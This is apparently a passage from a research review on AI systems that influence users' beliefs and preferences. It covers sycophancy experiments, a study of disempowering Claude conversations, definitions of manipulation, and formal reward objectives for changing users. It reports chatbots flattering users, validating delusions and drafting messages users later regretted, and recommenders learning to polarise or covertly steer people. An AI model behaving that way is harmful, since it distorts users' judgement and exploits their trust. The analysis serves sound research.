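| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship | Likelihood of using the adviser again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute | 804 | +2.07 | −1.34 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, with the adviser labelled human or AI | 801 | +1.55 | −1.04 | +0.96 |
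| Own dispute, live chat | 800 | +1.03 | −0.49 | +0.61 |

People also trusted the sycophantic advisers more and rated their replies as better. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 50% of those who had received sycophantic advice apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had been criticised. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person or consider their point of view, which may partly explain the difference.

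A warning that the advice came from an AI would probably not help much. In the second experiment, participants trusted the adviser less and thought its reply was worse when the researchers labelled it as an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Some people described a sycophantic model as "objective" or "fair" when it had only repeated their own view.

People changed in these experiments, at least briefly, but it is less certain how much of the change flattery caused, because nobody received a neutral reply. Criticism may have made people more contrite, which would explain some of the gap between the groups. Cheng and colleagues had tried writing neutral replies, but readers often took them as approval. In the live chats, some participants may have been in the right, so reassuring them wouldn't have been a mistake.

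The researchers measured people's responses straight after a single interaction, so the effects may fade within a day. They also measured only judgements about one dispute and intentions towards one person. Someone might become surer that her brother owes her an apology without caring any less about him or about being fair.

The results also don't establish that the changed users were easier to serve. Sycophantic replies earned better ratings and made people surer of themselves, but the ratings may have risen only because people enjoy hearing that they are right. To find out whether the change in users also mattered, researchers could use the test proposed earlier for feeds and later have both groups rate the same chatbot. People used to constant agreement might be *harder* to please with an honest answer, which would still give a company that trains on ratings a reason to keep its chatbot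 agreeing with them.

### Harmful patterns in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues, two of whom were at Anthropic, looked for related problems in 1.5 million conversations that people had with the company's chatbot, Claude, over a week in December 2025. They defined a person as disempowered to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that aren't authentically hers, or acts against her values. Under this definition, changing how people do things doesn't in itself disempower them. For example, someone who can no longer navigate by the stars because she has GPS can still get where she wants to go.

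A transcript seldom shows what a person truly values, so the researchers had language models rate each relevant conversation for its *potential* to disempower the user. A patient's reliance on a doctor similarly creates a potential for harm, even if the doctor behaves well. The researchers looked separately for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user who acted on a false belief or regretted sending a message that Claude had written.

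About 1,140 conversations, or 0.076%, had severe potential to distort someone's view of reality. Moderate or severe potential of any kind was much more common in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, at about 8%, than in those about software, at under 1%. In the worst cases, the chatbot agreed with people who believed that family members or intelligence services were persecuting them, or that they were prophets. It did this more by validating what users already believed than by inventing falsehoods. Other people asked the chatbot to write out romantic messages in full and tell them when to send them, and appeared to use the messages as written.

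The researchers found signs of actual harm to people's grasp of reality in 0.048% of conversations, and signs that people had acted against their values in 0.018%. Some users had acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent messages Claude had drafted and later felt the words weren't their own.

Sharma and colleagues regard these rates as lower bounds, since people who regret taking advice may never return to say so. But the rates could also be too high. If the classifier wrongly flagged one conversation in 5,000 as severe, those errors would account for 300 of the 1,140 severe cases. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale, which isn't precise enough to rule out that error rate.

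The study also had no comparison group. A man may ask a chatbot whether his colleagues are spying on him because he already believes they are. The transcripts can show him becoming more convinced during the conversation, but not what he would have believed without it. The regretted messages are better evidence of influence, because those users said they should have listened to their own intuition.

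Sharma and colleagues found that, among conversations with at least moderate potential for harm, signs of actual harm were more common when users were strongly attached to Claude or treated it as an authority. Attachment might make people easier to influence, or people in trouble might be more likely to become attached. Williams and colleagues noted in 2024 that the best-known cases of chatbots encouraging vulnerable people to do dangerous things had occurred on some of the few platforms known to train on user feedback. We can't tell from a handful of cases whether the training was responsible, particularly because such platforms attract people who want an emotional bond.

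Among conversations that users chose to rate, those with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user became more common over the year to late 2025. The rise was steepest after May 2025, around when Anthropic released new models, but the researchers couldn't tell whether it came from changes in the models, the users or people's trust in AI.

These conversations also received thumbs-up ratings more often than average. This could mean that people approve of replies that weaken their judgement, but there are more innocent explanations. People may give more generous ratings when discussing their relationships than when fixing code, whatever the chatbot tells them. Some may also sincerely want someone else to decide.

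Comparing different replies to the same message would be more informative. Sharma and colleagues did this with artificial prompts and a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. The model sometimes preferred the reply with more potential to disempower the user. A chatbot trained on its scores could therefore learn some of the same habits even if it were never trained on users' ratings.

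## Which changes in a person count as manipulation

Teachers, therapists and friends change what people want, and people often thank them for it, so influencing someone's preferences can't be wrong in itself.

Some researchers nevertheless propose counting all intentional influence by an AI system as manipulation, even when it does no harm. Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, object that this would include a system that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises. Such a system has an incentive to change what pupils believe, and would be useless without one. People can also ask for influence, for example by telling a video site that they want to become more interested in maths.

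### Incentive, covertness and harm

Carroll and colleagues describe four features that other definitions of manipulation combine in different ways: an incentive to change the person, intent, covertness and harm. They don't settle on a definition of their own. They are mainly interested in systems that manipulate people even though no designer wanted them to.

Researchers can look for an incentive to manipulate with causal diagrams like those of Everitt and colleagues, but it isn't always clear how to draw them, because a person's beliefs and preferences are hard to separate. Finding an incentive doesn't prove manipulation, since many systems never learn to act on their incentives. A language model can also learn manipulative techniques from novels and web pages, because imitating such text well reduces its error in training. An investigator who examined only the reward from later fine-tuning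 would miss this.

Influence is covert to the extent that the person doesn't know how the system is influencing her. Carroll and colleagues think that manipulation probably has to be covert. If the person knows about the influence, they consider it persuasion when she accepts it and coercion when she doesn't. These categories don't cover the familiar case of a reader who answers insulting posts every evening, knows exactly why the feed shows them to her, and wishes it would stop. She could close the app, so the feed isn't coercing her, at least if coercion means leaving someone with only one acceptable choice.

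Researchers could ask users what they have noticed, but users may misunderstand the system, and asking whether it changed them makes them more likely to say yes. It is also unclear what users would need to know. When Cheng and colleagues told people that the advice they received came from an AI, they knew a system was involved, but not that it agreed with them whatever they had done.

Carroll and colleagues quote one definition of harm, under which an action harms someone if she would have been better off without it. To apply this to a feed, a researcher has to choose what to compare it with, such as a random feed, a chronological one, a competitor's or none at all, and then decide what counts as better off. People also disagree about whether manipulation has to be harmful. For example, many more people register as organ donors when donation is the default, largely because changing the default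 takes effort. Some would call this beneficial manipulation, while others would say it harms people by bypassing their judgement.

### Whether a trained system can have intent

Intent is the most disputed of the four features. A system that experiments might, by chance, show someone a harmful and misleading item just once. Calling that manipulation seems too strict, even if the item earned a reward. Carroll and colleagues therefore want a notion of intent that separates accidents from systematic behaviour. They say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether machines have minds, and that designers remain responsible for what they build.

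That leaves the problem of how to tell. Hal Ashton, one of the paper's authors, had earlier adapted a definition from criminal law. A system intends a result of its action if:

1. it could have acted differently;
2. it can observe whether the result occurs;
3. it foresees that the action will cause the result; and
4. the result benefits it.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender, which learned to polarise users before serving them, meets some of these conditions. It could have shown other articles, and it got more clicks from polarised users. But its data covered only articles and clicks, so it couldn't observe anyone's politics directly. Its training method also estimates the reward from each choice without forecasting how the user will change. On Ashton's definition, it may have intended the extra clicks, but probably not the polarisation.

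A test based on behaviour gives a different answer. *Discovering Agents* defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions affected the world differently. Carroll and colleagues suggest applying this definition to influence: a system seems to be planning if it adapts to maintain or increase its effect on a person. The simulated recommender fits this description, since it showed unpopular articles only to users whose views could change.

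Users who are easy to influence suffer the same harm whether the recommender itself adapts to them or only follows estimates produced by training. The distinction has some bearing on whether the recommender deserves blame, but it matters much less to a company deciding whether to withdraw the system. The behavioural test is also more practical, because an investigator can vary the users without having to find a plan inside the system.

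Philosophers disagree about what a person must intend for their influence to count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues contrast two accounts. Daniel Susser and co-authors define manipulation as intentional and covert influence that exploits someone's weaknesses as a decision-maker. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator has an aim and is reckless about how to achieve it. Baron's account is easier to apply to trained systems, because a feed trained on clicks has something like an aim, and if its reward ignores how it gets the clicks, the result is very like recklessness. The law also varies, and manipulating a financial market requires intent in the United States but not in the United Kingdom.

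### Four tests and four cases

The four features don't settle which changes in preferences are acceptable, because deciding whether a change did harm requires some standard for judging it. There are four obvious candidates. A change is acceptable if:

1. **Earlier self:** by her old preferences, the user would have approved of it beforehand, had she known what the system would do and how she would turn out.
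2. **Later self:** by her new preferences, and with the same knowledge, she approves of it afterwards.
3. **Baseline:** her preferences would have changed in the same way without the system.
4. **Reasons:** she changed because of reasons and evidence that she could examine, and she wouldn't have changed if she had found them false or irrelevant.

In four hypothetical cases, an adaptive system changes the person using it. A music service adds West African guitar music to the playlists of a listener who has only ever played rock, and a year later she loves it. Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat better, but it soothes her worries until she is happy eating badly. A man finds a companion chatbot such easy company that he sees his friends less and no longer minds. A pupil who hates chemistry learns it from a tutoring program and comes to love it.

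| Case | Earlier self | Later self | Baseline | Reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Music service | Probably passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Health assistant | Fails | Passes | Depends on whether she would have given up anyway | Fails |
| Companion | Probably fails | Passes | Depends on whether he would have drifted away anyway | Fails |
| Tutor | Fails, unless she wished she liked chemistry | Passes | Fails | Mostly passes |

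Most people would probably accept what happened to the listener and the pupil, but worry about Alice and the man with the companion. No single test separates the cases that way.

### What she wanted to want

The earlier-self test works well in Alice's case. Carroll and colleagues, who invented her for their 2024 paper, point out that she might originally have been horrified by the outcome. But the test treats everyone's original preferences as authoritative, however bad they are. In another of the paper's examples, Charlie starts using a therapy chatbot when he still endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot that defers to his initial preferences would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. The chemistry pupil, who began the year wanting to drop the subject, presents a milder version of the same problem.

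It helps to ask what people want to want. In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt calls a desire about one's own desires a *second-order desire*. He describes two drug addicts with the same craving. One also wants to abstain and wants to act on that desire, so when he gives in to the craving, he does so against his will. The other wouldn't get rid of his craving even if he could. Kanwal and Tran place such higher-order preferences among the commitments that make up a person's identity, separate from momentary wants.

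Alice had a second-order desire of this kind. She asked the assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, because she expected cravings and didn't want to give in to them. By soothing her, the assistant strengthened the desire she had asked it to resist. The chemistry pupil may also have had a second-order desire. She may have hated chemistry but wished she liked it, perhaps because she wanted to be a vet. The tutor passes the test only if she had such a wish, although she may be just as glad of the result without it.

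Services could ask people about these desires. Carroll and colleagues suggest that Meta could ask users how much time they would want to spend on Facebook next month, and consider their answers when making recommendations. They note that a platform has a conflict of interest if users want to spend less time on it, and that it may be wrong to respect some of these wishes. Someone who cheats his customers might sincerely want an assistant to help him stop feeling sorry for them. He would approve of the change before and after it happened, but his customers would have good reason to object.

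### The fox and the grapes

Second-order desires can change too, so a system can always pass the later-self test by changing someone thoroughly enough. Frankfurt's contented addict may once have been the reluctant one, until years of craving wore down his resistance. He would now pass the test, as do all four people in the table.

Kanwal and Tran use a version of the test as one of several limits on a system. They compare what happened with a readily available alternative, use the user's preferences at the end to measure how dissatisfied she is with the difference, and set a maximum for that dissatisfaction. They acknowledge that the result depends on when she is asked. The man with the companion might be content in March but regret in June that he had lost touch with his friends.

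The philosopher Jon Elster explains in *Sour Grapes* (1983) why contentment can be poor evidence that someone has lost nothing. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. If we count only satisfied wants, the fox loses nothing by going without. Elster objects that the fox dislikes the grapes only because it can't have them, so its dislike can't justify denying it the grapes. An *adaptive preference*, in this sense, forms when someone comes to want less because less is available, without noticing or choosing the change.

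Elster distinguishes adaptive preferences from those people form by deliberately training themselves to be content with what they can have, and from those they form by learning through experience what they like. Reversibility helps to separate adaptive preferences from learned ones. Someone who has learned to prefer the countryside will still prefer it when a flat in the city becomes available, but an adaptive preference for the countryside would tend to reverse.

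Researchers could therefore find out more about the man with the companion by giving him easy opportunities to see people for a few weeks, such as a regular dinner with neighbours, and seeing whether he starts to want company again. If he does, his contentment was probably adaptive. If he doesn't, he may have learned that he likes solitude, or he may have lost the confidence to be with people.

It also matters whether he was isolated before he began using the chatbot. If illness had already kept him at home, the chatbot made a bad situation easier to bear, and few people would want to take it away. If he had friends and the chatbot displaced them, it helped cause the lack of company he then adapted to. He might seem equally content in both cases, so the provider couldn't tell them apart by asking how satisfied he was.

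### What would have happened anyway

The baseline test avoids asking either self for approval. Kanwal and Tran give it a mathematical form that allows a limited amount of influence. Let θ_t stand for the user's preferences at time t, π for the system's policy and π₀ for a baseline policy, and let d measure the distance between two sets of preferences. The influence at time t is

Δ_t = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

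where E means the average over the ways that things might turn out. A policy is acceptable only if Δ_t never exceeds a limit δ, and the sum of Δ_t over the whole period doesn't exceed a limit B. The limit δ restricts how far the user can be from the baseline at any one time, and B restricts the total over the period.

Because the formula compares averages, it can miss a large change. Suppose a reader's politics are scored on a scale from −1 to 1, and she would stay at 0 without the feed. If the feed is equally likely to move her to −1 or to 1, her average position is still 0, so the measured influence is zero even though she is certain to end up at an extreme. The definition of influence in the 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues would detect this change, because it compares the probabilities of all the ways her preferences could develop.

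A bigger problem is that the baseline needn't be good for the person. Suppose Alice asks an assistant to keep her from giving up on healthy eating, which she would otherwise do by spring. If the assistant instead soothes her into giving up by spring, it still passes the test. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate where someone's existing course involves addiction or discrimination. In those cases, a system might have to change people's preferences to help them.

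The strict test also rejects the music service and the tutoring program, since neither change would have happened without them. For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline. The program then passes if a good teacher would also have got the pupil to love chemistry. This is sensible, but most of the moral judgement then lies in choosing the baseline. If the baseline were an ordinary teacher whose pupils mostly went on hating chemistry, the same program would fail.

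### Reasons, and control over the process

Under the reasons test, soothing Alice was wrong because the assistant changed how she felt about her health without telling her anything about it. If her worries had been exaggerated and the assistant had shown her normal test results, she would have had a good reason to relax, and the change would rightly have passed the reasons test. The chemistry pupil's change passes if she came to love the subject by understanding it. The verdict is less clear if she mainly enjoys collecting the program's points and badges.

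The test is too strict in the case of the music service. The listener came to like West African guitar by hearing it often, without anyone arguing her into it. Carroll and colleagues mention a similar difficulty with graphic pictures of what smoking does to the body. The pictures may give smokers no new information, but they aren't clearly manipulative.

It can also be too lenient, because people can mislead each other with true statements. In an example from the same paper, someone who doesn't want you to board a plane tells you about recent crashes. Even if you checked every word, you would end up with an exaggerated idea of the danger. Another of the limits proposed by Kanwal and Tran covers this case by requiring that the expected factual error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences doesn't increase. But a person can come to like a song, or stop missing his friends, without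 believing anything false.

Nora Ammann's *The Problem of Legitimate Value Change* (2024) also judges a change by how it came about, but puts more weight on self-determination than on argument. A change is more legitimate the more the person directs the process and can slow, stop or redirect it. A man who suspects he is missing something in jazz might go to concerts until he loves it. Someone else might come to love jazz in a cult that uses drugs and psychological pressure to make members love it. Both end up with the same taste, so the difference in legitimacy must come from the process. A person who becomes obsessed with jazz because of a recommendation feed falls somewhere in between. She didn't set out to change, and the feed may be hard to put down, but nobody forced her to watch.

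This account handles the music service better than the reasons test does, as long as the listener can easily skip songs and tell the service to stop. It also points to changes that a system prevents. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a 2023 workshop abstract, argues that AI systems should not cause illegitimate changes in values or prevent legitimate ones. A service that played the listener only rock would not change her taste against her will, but it might keep her from discovering other music she could enjoy.

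A person can direct a process without being able to stop it. For example, she might sign up for a month of treatment in a clinic that won't let her leave early. Many people would still call the resulting change legitimate, because she gave up control knowingly and for a limited time. Users rarely agree to anything so definite when they open a feed.

The tests might work better in combination. If passing either the earlier-self test or the reasons test were enough, the listener and the pupil would probably pass, while Alice and the man with the companion would probably fail. But this rule would also accept the cheat who wanted to stop feeling sorry for his customers. Kanwal and Tran instead require a system to stay within all their limits at once. This makes manipulation harder to excuse, but it could rule out a tutor whose pupil changes a lot in a short time, unless someone sets the limits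 with that pupil in mind.

### Harm when wants stay the same

A company can also exploit people whose preferences never change. *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2025) models a platform that offers a user one product at a time. She always values a good product at 1 and a bad one at 0, and she learns about a product by using it. Only bad products show faults, and they all do eventually, but a "glossy" one shows none until the gloss wears off. The paper's examples include mobile games that attract players with sophisticated graphics and early success. An earlier version, *A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (2023), also mentions credit cards and subscriptions whose costs come later.

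The user knows that some bad products are glossy, and she updates her beliefs correctly as she goes. At each moment, the platform charges her exactly what she thinks the product is worth, which is the probability that it is good. Her only mistake is that she doesn't realise the platform can tell which products start out glossy, from its data on similar users, so she learns nothing from its choice of what to offer her.

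Suppose that half of all products are good, half of the bad ones are glossy, and gloss never wears off. She starts by paying 0.5 for a product. As time passes without bad news, she can gradually rule out the bad products that aren't glossy, and her estimate rises towards

0.5 / (0.5 + 0.25) ≈ 0.67.

If the platform knows no more than she does, the price is fair on average. If it has deliberately offered her a glossy product, she ends up paying nearly 0.67 for something worthless. The platform may prefer such a product even if she initially rates another slightly higher, because her opinion of the glossy one is sure to keep rising.

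The same information can help her if gloss wears off quickly. The platform then has reason to avoid glossy products, because she would soon find out they were bad. In this example, about 67% of the products that aren't glossy are good, but at first she pays only 0.5. The platform profits whether gloss fades quickly or slowly, but Acemoglu and colleagues prove that its information makes users better off when gloss is short-lived enough and worse off when it is long-lived enough.

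Adding products can make matters worse when gloss is long-lived and products look about equally promising to the user, because it gives the platform more chances to find a glossy one. In the example, a quarter of all products are glossy, so the chance that at least one is glossy is 58% with three products and 94% with ten.

The platform has an incentive, it plans ahead by assumption, its influence is covert and the user loses money. A safeguard that monitored only her underlying preferences would not detect a problem, because those preferences don't change. The reasons test could also miss it, because she reasoned correctly from real evidence, a long period of use without trouble. But she couldn't examine why the platform had offered her that product. A limit on factual error would detect the harm, because her estimate of the chance that a worthless product is good rises from 50% to nearly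 67%.

The model doesn't show how common such manipulation is. In the model, glossy products are always bad, although Acemoglu and colleagues say the results hold as long as bad products are more likely to be glossy. The user also never realises what the platform knows, and the harm depends on this. If she did realise, she could treat any offer other than the product she rated highest as a sign of manipulation, and the platform could then no longer use its extra information. The paper leaves open whether real users will become suspicious enough for that as they get used to such platforms.

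## Whose preferences the objective should count

The tests in the last section apply to a change that somebody can already describe. The designer of a training objective has to decide earlier and in more detail. The objective must score every step, and if the user changes along the way, the designer has to choose which version of her to base the score on. Carroll and colleagues (2024) formalised this choice and compared eight answers to it.

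### A reward function for each state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually models a system's task as a *Markov decision process*. At each step the world is in some state s, the system takes an action a, the world moves to a new state s′, and a fixed reward function R(s, a, s′) scores the step.

A *dynamic-reward Markov decision process* adds a user whose judgement can change. It has five parts:

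- S, the possible states of the outside world;
- Θ, the user's possible cognitive states, where a cognitive state θ includes anything that affects her judgement, such as her preferences, beliefs and mood;
- A, the system's possible actions;
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world and the user move to s′ and θ′ after action a;
- R_θ(s, a, s′), a separate reward function for each θ.

Each reward function can score any step, even one at which the user would be in a different state of mind. For example, a sober man may have firm views about what his friends should do when he is drunk. A single step can therefore have as many scores as the user has possible states of mind.

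Carroll and colleagues argue that if a single reward function treats a person's state of mind as one more fact about the world, it either leaves open whose preferences count or settles the question without saying so. The obvious reading of such a function is that the person's current self scores each step, which is only one of the eight answers.

A policy is *optimal with respect to θ* if it maximises

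E[Σ_t R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})],

with the same θ judging every step. The process is *normatively ambiguous* if no policy is optimal with respect to every θ that the user could reach. When one policy is best by all her reward functions, the designer can simply choose it. Otherwise somebody has to take sides.

### Bob and Diana

Bob, from an earlier section, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would come to like them if he saw them. At each step the system can either show him some, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which returns him to his natural state. The two versions of Bob score these actions as follows.

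| Who is judging | Do nothing | Show conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

Natural Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he has started to like them, while the conspiracy theorist wants it always to show them, even if he has lost interest. No policy satisfies both, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

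If the system adds up the scores Bob gives at the time, the first exposure subtracts 100 points and each later one adds 100, as before. Doing nothing adds 10 points a step, so influence first has the higher total at the third step, with 100 points against 30.

Most people would want the system to leave Bob alone. Carroll and colleagues then use the same numbers in a different story. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which energises her, or do nothing, which leaves her tired. When tired, Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she thinks the trainer should nudge her even when she is too tired to want it.

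Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana, though some would call that paternalistic. But a formula that uses only the states, actions, probabilities and scores must give the same answer for her as for Bob. If the right answers differ, any such formula will be wrong for at least one of them.

The argument works only if the numbers for Bob and Diana match. They could match even though Bob's horror of conspiracy theories is surely stronger than Diana's irritation at a nudge, because scores collected from different people have no common scale and a −100 from each could easily mean different things. A designer could enlarge the model to record what distinguishes the two cases, such as whether the new preference rests on false beliefs. Carroll and colleagues accept that their models leave out relevant facts, but doubt that anyone could list and measure all of them for a system as open-ended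 as a social media feed.

### Eight objectives

Their other main example is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In it, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he becomes a poet, he will hate it.

In the table, R_θ(t) is the score that θ gives to step t, H is the horizon, and P_noop is a probability when the system does nothing ("noop" is short for "no operation"). Bob starts in his natural state, with a horizon of at least three, and Derek starts ambitious.

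| Objective | What the system maximises | Best policy with Bob | Best policy with Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | E[Σ_t R_{θ_t}(t)] | Show conspiracy theories | Leave him alone |
| Final | E[Σ_t R_{θ_H}(t)] | Show conspiracy theories | Encourage poetry until the last step |
| Initial | E[Σ_t R_{θ_0}(t)] | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Natural-shifts | E[Σ_t Σ_θ P_noop(θ_t = θ) R_θ(t)] | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
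| Constrained real-time | E[Σ_t R_{θ_t}(t)], if θ_0, θ_1, … keep the probabilities they have under P_noop | Do nothing | Leave him alone |
| Myopic | E[R_{θ_t}(t)], separately at each step | Do nothing | Encourage poetry |
| Privileged | E[Σ_t R_{θ_p}(t)], for a chosen θ_p | Depends on θ_p | Depends on θ_p |
| Pareto-efficient unambiguous desirability | No single sum (defined below) | Do nothing | Leave him alone |

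### Judging by the person now, or afterwards

The case for real-time reward is that the person living through a moment should judge it. This protects Derek, because his unhappiness as a poet counts against making him one, but it doesn't protect Bob, whose later enthusiasm outweighs his first objection.

The case for converting Bob assumes that 100 points from natural Bob are worth the same as 100 from the conspiracy theorist he would become. If they are, and the scores are right, Bob spends one bad step and then many good ones, so perhaps the system should convert him. But if natural Bob knew how the system would use his scores, he could protect himself by making his objection grow with the horizon. The conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores in reply, and the two could keep escalating indefinitely.

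Carroll and colleagues also give an example in which maximising real-time reward goes against what every version of the person prefers. In her original state, she gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced. In her influenced state, she gives 25 for being left alone and 20 for being influenced. Both versions therefore prefer to be left alone by 5 points. Over ten steps, leaving her alone earns 50, while influencing her until the last step earns 185, because the influenced version scores both options higher. Someone might still think it good to make her happier overall, but the system would be doing so against the stated wishes of both versions.

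Under the myopic objective, the system gains nothing from changing someone for a later reward, so it leaves natural Bob alone. But if he has already become a conspiracy theorist for some other reason, the system keeps serving him conspiracy theories. It also encourages Derek, because the ambitious Derek approves of the next step and the objective ignores his later unhappiness. The system still gains from influence that is rewarded immediately, as clickbait is, and it may be less able to do useful things that take several steps.

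The final objective judges every step by the person's last preferences. People often understand their lives better later on, so their last judgement may be the best informed. But the system can influence what those last preferences are. Even with a horizon of one step, it scores higher by converting Bob into a conspiracy theorist, who gives that step 100 points, than by doing nothing, which natural Bob would give 10. Natural Bob's rating of −100 for being converted isn't counted. With Derek, the best policy is to encourage him until the last step and then stop, so that the ambitious Derek returns and approves of all the poetry that made him miserable.

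### Judging by the person at the start

The initial objective seems like the natural remedy. It scores every step by the person's original preferences, so the system can't raise its score by changing what the person wants, which keeps Natural Bob safe.

If the system first learns Bob's preferences after he has become a conspiracy theorist, it will keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he loses interest, it will win him back. This is called *preference lock-in*, because the system keeps a person's preferences as they were when it learned them. Carroll and colleagues adapted the idea from worries that advanced AI could fix a whole society's values in place. Learning Bob's preferences again every few months might not help, since he will still want conspiracy theories if the system has kept him a conspiracy theorist.

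Optimizing the initial objective can also change the preferences it is meant to serve. Derek originally rates being a poet highly, so the system encourages him, and the encouragement makes him hate writing poetry. In the paper's example, he then scores each step at −10, but those scores don't count because the objective uses only his original preferences. With different numbers, the gap between his original and later scores could be arbitrarily large.

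In another example, a man drinks one unit of water a day but wants to drink two. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for, so the best way to satisfy his original preference is to frighten him about dehydration until he aims for three. He then drinks two, which scores 0 by his original preference, up from −1, but −5 by his new one, because he is anxious and still missing his target. The paper calls the example slightly implausible, but people do set their watches fast for similar reasons.

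The privileged objective lets designers choose any version of the person as the judge, including one who has never existed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, proposed acting on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster. If designers privilege natural Bob and energised Diana, the system does what most people would think right in both cases. But designers have to know the right answers before they can choose the judges, and ideal versions of people can't give ratings. Privileging the ambitious Derek would also leave him miserable.

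*AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* cites a compromise from the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who proposes that rational choice should follow a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values. With equal weights on the two Bobs, doing nothing averages −45 points a step and showing conspiracy theories averages 0, so the system converts him. Natural Bob needs about 65% of the weight to prevent this. Tired Diana would need the same share to stop the nudges, so anyone who wants to protect Bob and nudge Diana must give them different weights. Choosing the weights therefore requires deciding whose preferences should count, which is the question the formula was meant to settle.

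### Judging by the person without the system

The natural-shifts objective is based on how people would have changed if the system had done nothing, so it doesn't hold them to their original preferences. At each step, it weights every possible version of a person by how likely they would have been to become that version by then. Bob would have stayed as he was, so the system leaves him alone.

Derek would also have kept dreaming of poetry, so the system encourages him and makes him unhappy. Another weakness, which the objective shares with the baseline test, is that a person may already have been on a bad course. If Bob's friends were going to make him a conspiracy theorist by spring, the objective would have the feed start serving him conspiracy theories then.

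Constrained real-time reward lets the system serve the person's current preferences in any way that leaves every possible course of those preferences exactly as likely as it would have been without the system. This constraint protects both Bob and Derek, and it prevents the trainer from nudging Diana. But almost anything useful changes people a little. Even recommending a good article on school budgets could breach the constraint, so in most of the paper's examples the only permitted policy is to do nothing. Another option, discussed in the next section, is to penalise the system for shifting preferences.

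### Giving every version a veto

Carroll and colleagues' own proposal is to allow influence only when every version of the person would prefer the result to inaction. Let EU_θ(π) be the total score that θ expects to give policy π, judging every step itself. A policy is *unambiguously desirable* if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ,

where π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system must choose one that is *Pareto efficient*, which means that no other passing policy is better for one version of the person and at least as good for all the rest. The combination is called ParetoUD for short. It generalises another suggestion of Pettigrew's, that a nudge is legitimate if people think it beneficial both before and after it.

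ParetoUD works well for Taylor, who can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The assistant can talk Taylor into either career or do nothing. Taylor would prefer whichever career Taylor had taken up, so the case is ambiguous. But Taylor would rank staying undecided last in all three situations. The assistant may therefore encourage either career, whereas the constrained real-time objective would leave Taylor undecided.

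ParetoUD recommends inaction for Bob and Derek, and Diana's tired self vetoes every nudge. The more the versions of a person disagree, the less the system can do. Inaction always meets ParetoUD's first condition, but it fails the second in Taylor's case, because another available option is better for every version of Taylor. Kanwal and Tran therefore slightly overstate the point when they say that inaction always satisfies ParetoUD.

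The veto also extends to versions of Taylor that should never exist. Suppose the assistant could, by months of bullying, turn Taylor into someone who would rather be stuck than do either job. The assistant is not planning to do this, but that version is reachable and can therefore veto both careers. Giving the system more ways to harm Taylor would thus reduce the ways it is allowed to help.

Unanimity also doesn't rule out all dubious influence. ParetoUD allows frightening the man who drinks too little water, because every version of him would rather he drank two units than one. Each version's score includes only its own level of worry, so none counts the added worry against the change. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the general limitation that their reward functions can't directly represent a preference about moving from one state of mind to another. The second-order desires in the last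 section were preferences of this kind.

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk unwanted influence or are too cautious. Their examples have two or three states of mind and invented scores, so they prove that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Carroll and colleagues also assume that designers know every version of the user and how she moves between them. Real designers don't, but the assumption makes the conclusion stronger, because even perfect information about people's stated preferences wouldn't settle which version of the user should judge.

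### What common training methods resemble

Few companies choose among these objectives deliberately. Carroll and colleagues argue that the timing of feedback makes much of the choice for them.

A feed trained by reinforcement learning to collect clicks over many steps resembles the real-time objective, because each click comes from the user as she is at that moment. A feed that ranks items by the probability of the next click resembles the myopic objective. A system that first learns a user's preferences and then acts on them for a long time resembles the initial objective, provided the learning stage didn't change her.

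For chatbots, the answer depends on what counts as a step. Chatbots are usually trained on annotators' choices between replies. If each word is a step, an annotator's mind can change as she reads, and she judges the whole reply from her final state of mind, as in the final objective, so training can reward flattery. If each reply is a step, the same training looks myopic because it rewards one reply at a time. A thumbs-up after every reply would resemble real-time reward if training added up the ratings over a whole conversation, while a single rating at the end would resemble final reward.

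Carroll and colleagues call these comparisons informal. They depend on the assumptions that the system can tell a person's state of mind from its records, that different people change by the same rules, and that training covers enough kinds of people. Annotators often judge conversations they took no part in, which gives the system an incentive to influence the annotator instead of the user. When one model learns from thousands of people in different moods, its reward may not match any one person's judgement at any time. The paper treats this mixed reward as a privileged reward that nobody chose.

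A designer who knows that a chatbot's training resembles the final objective has reason to test the chatbot for flattery, but the label is too loose to establish that it flatters.

### Limits on influence

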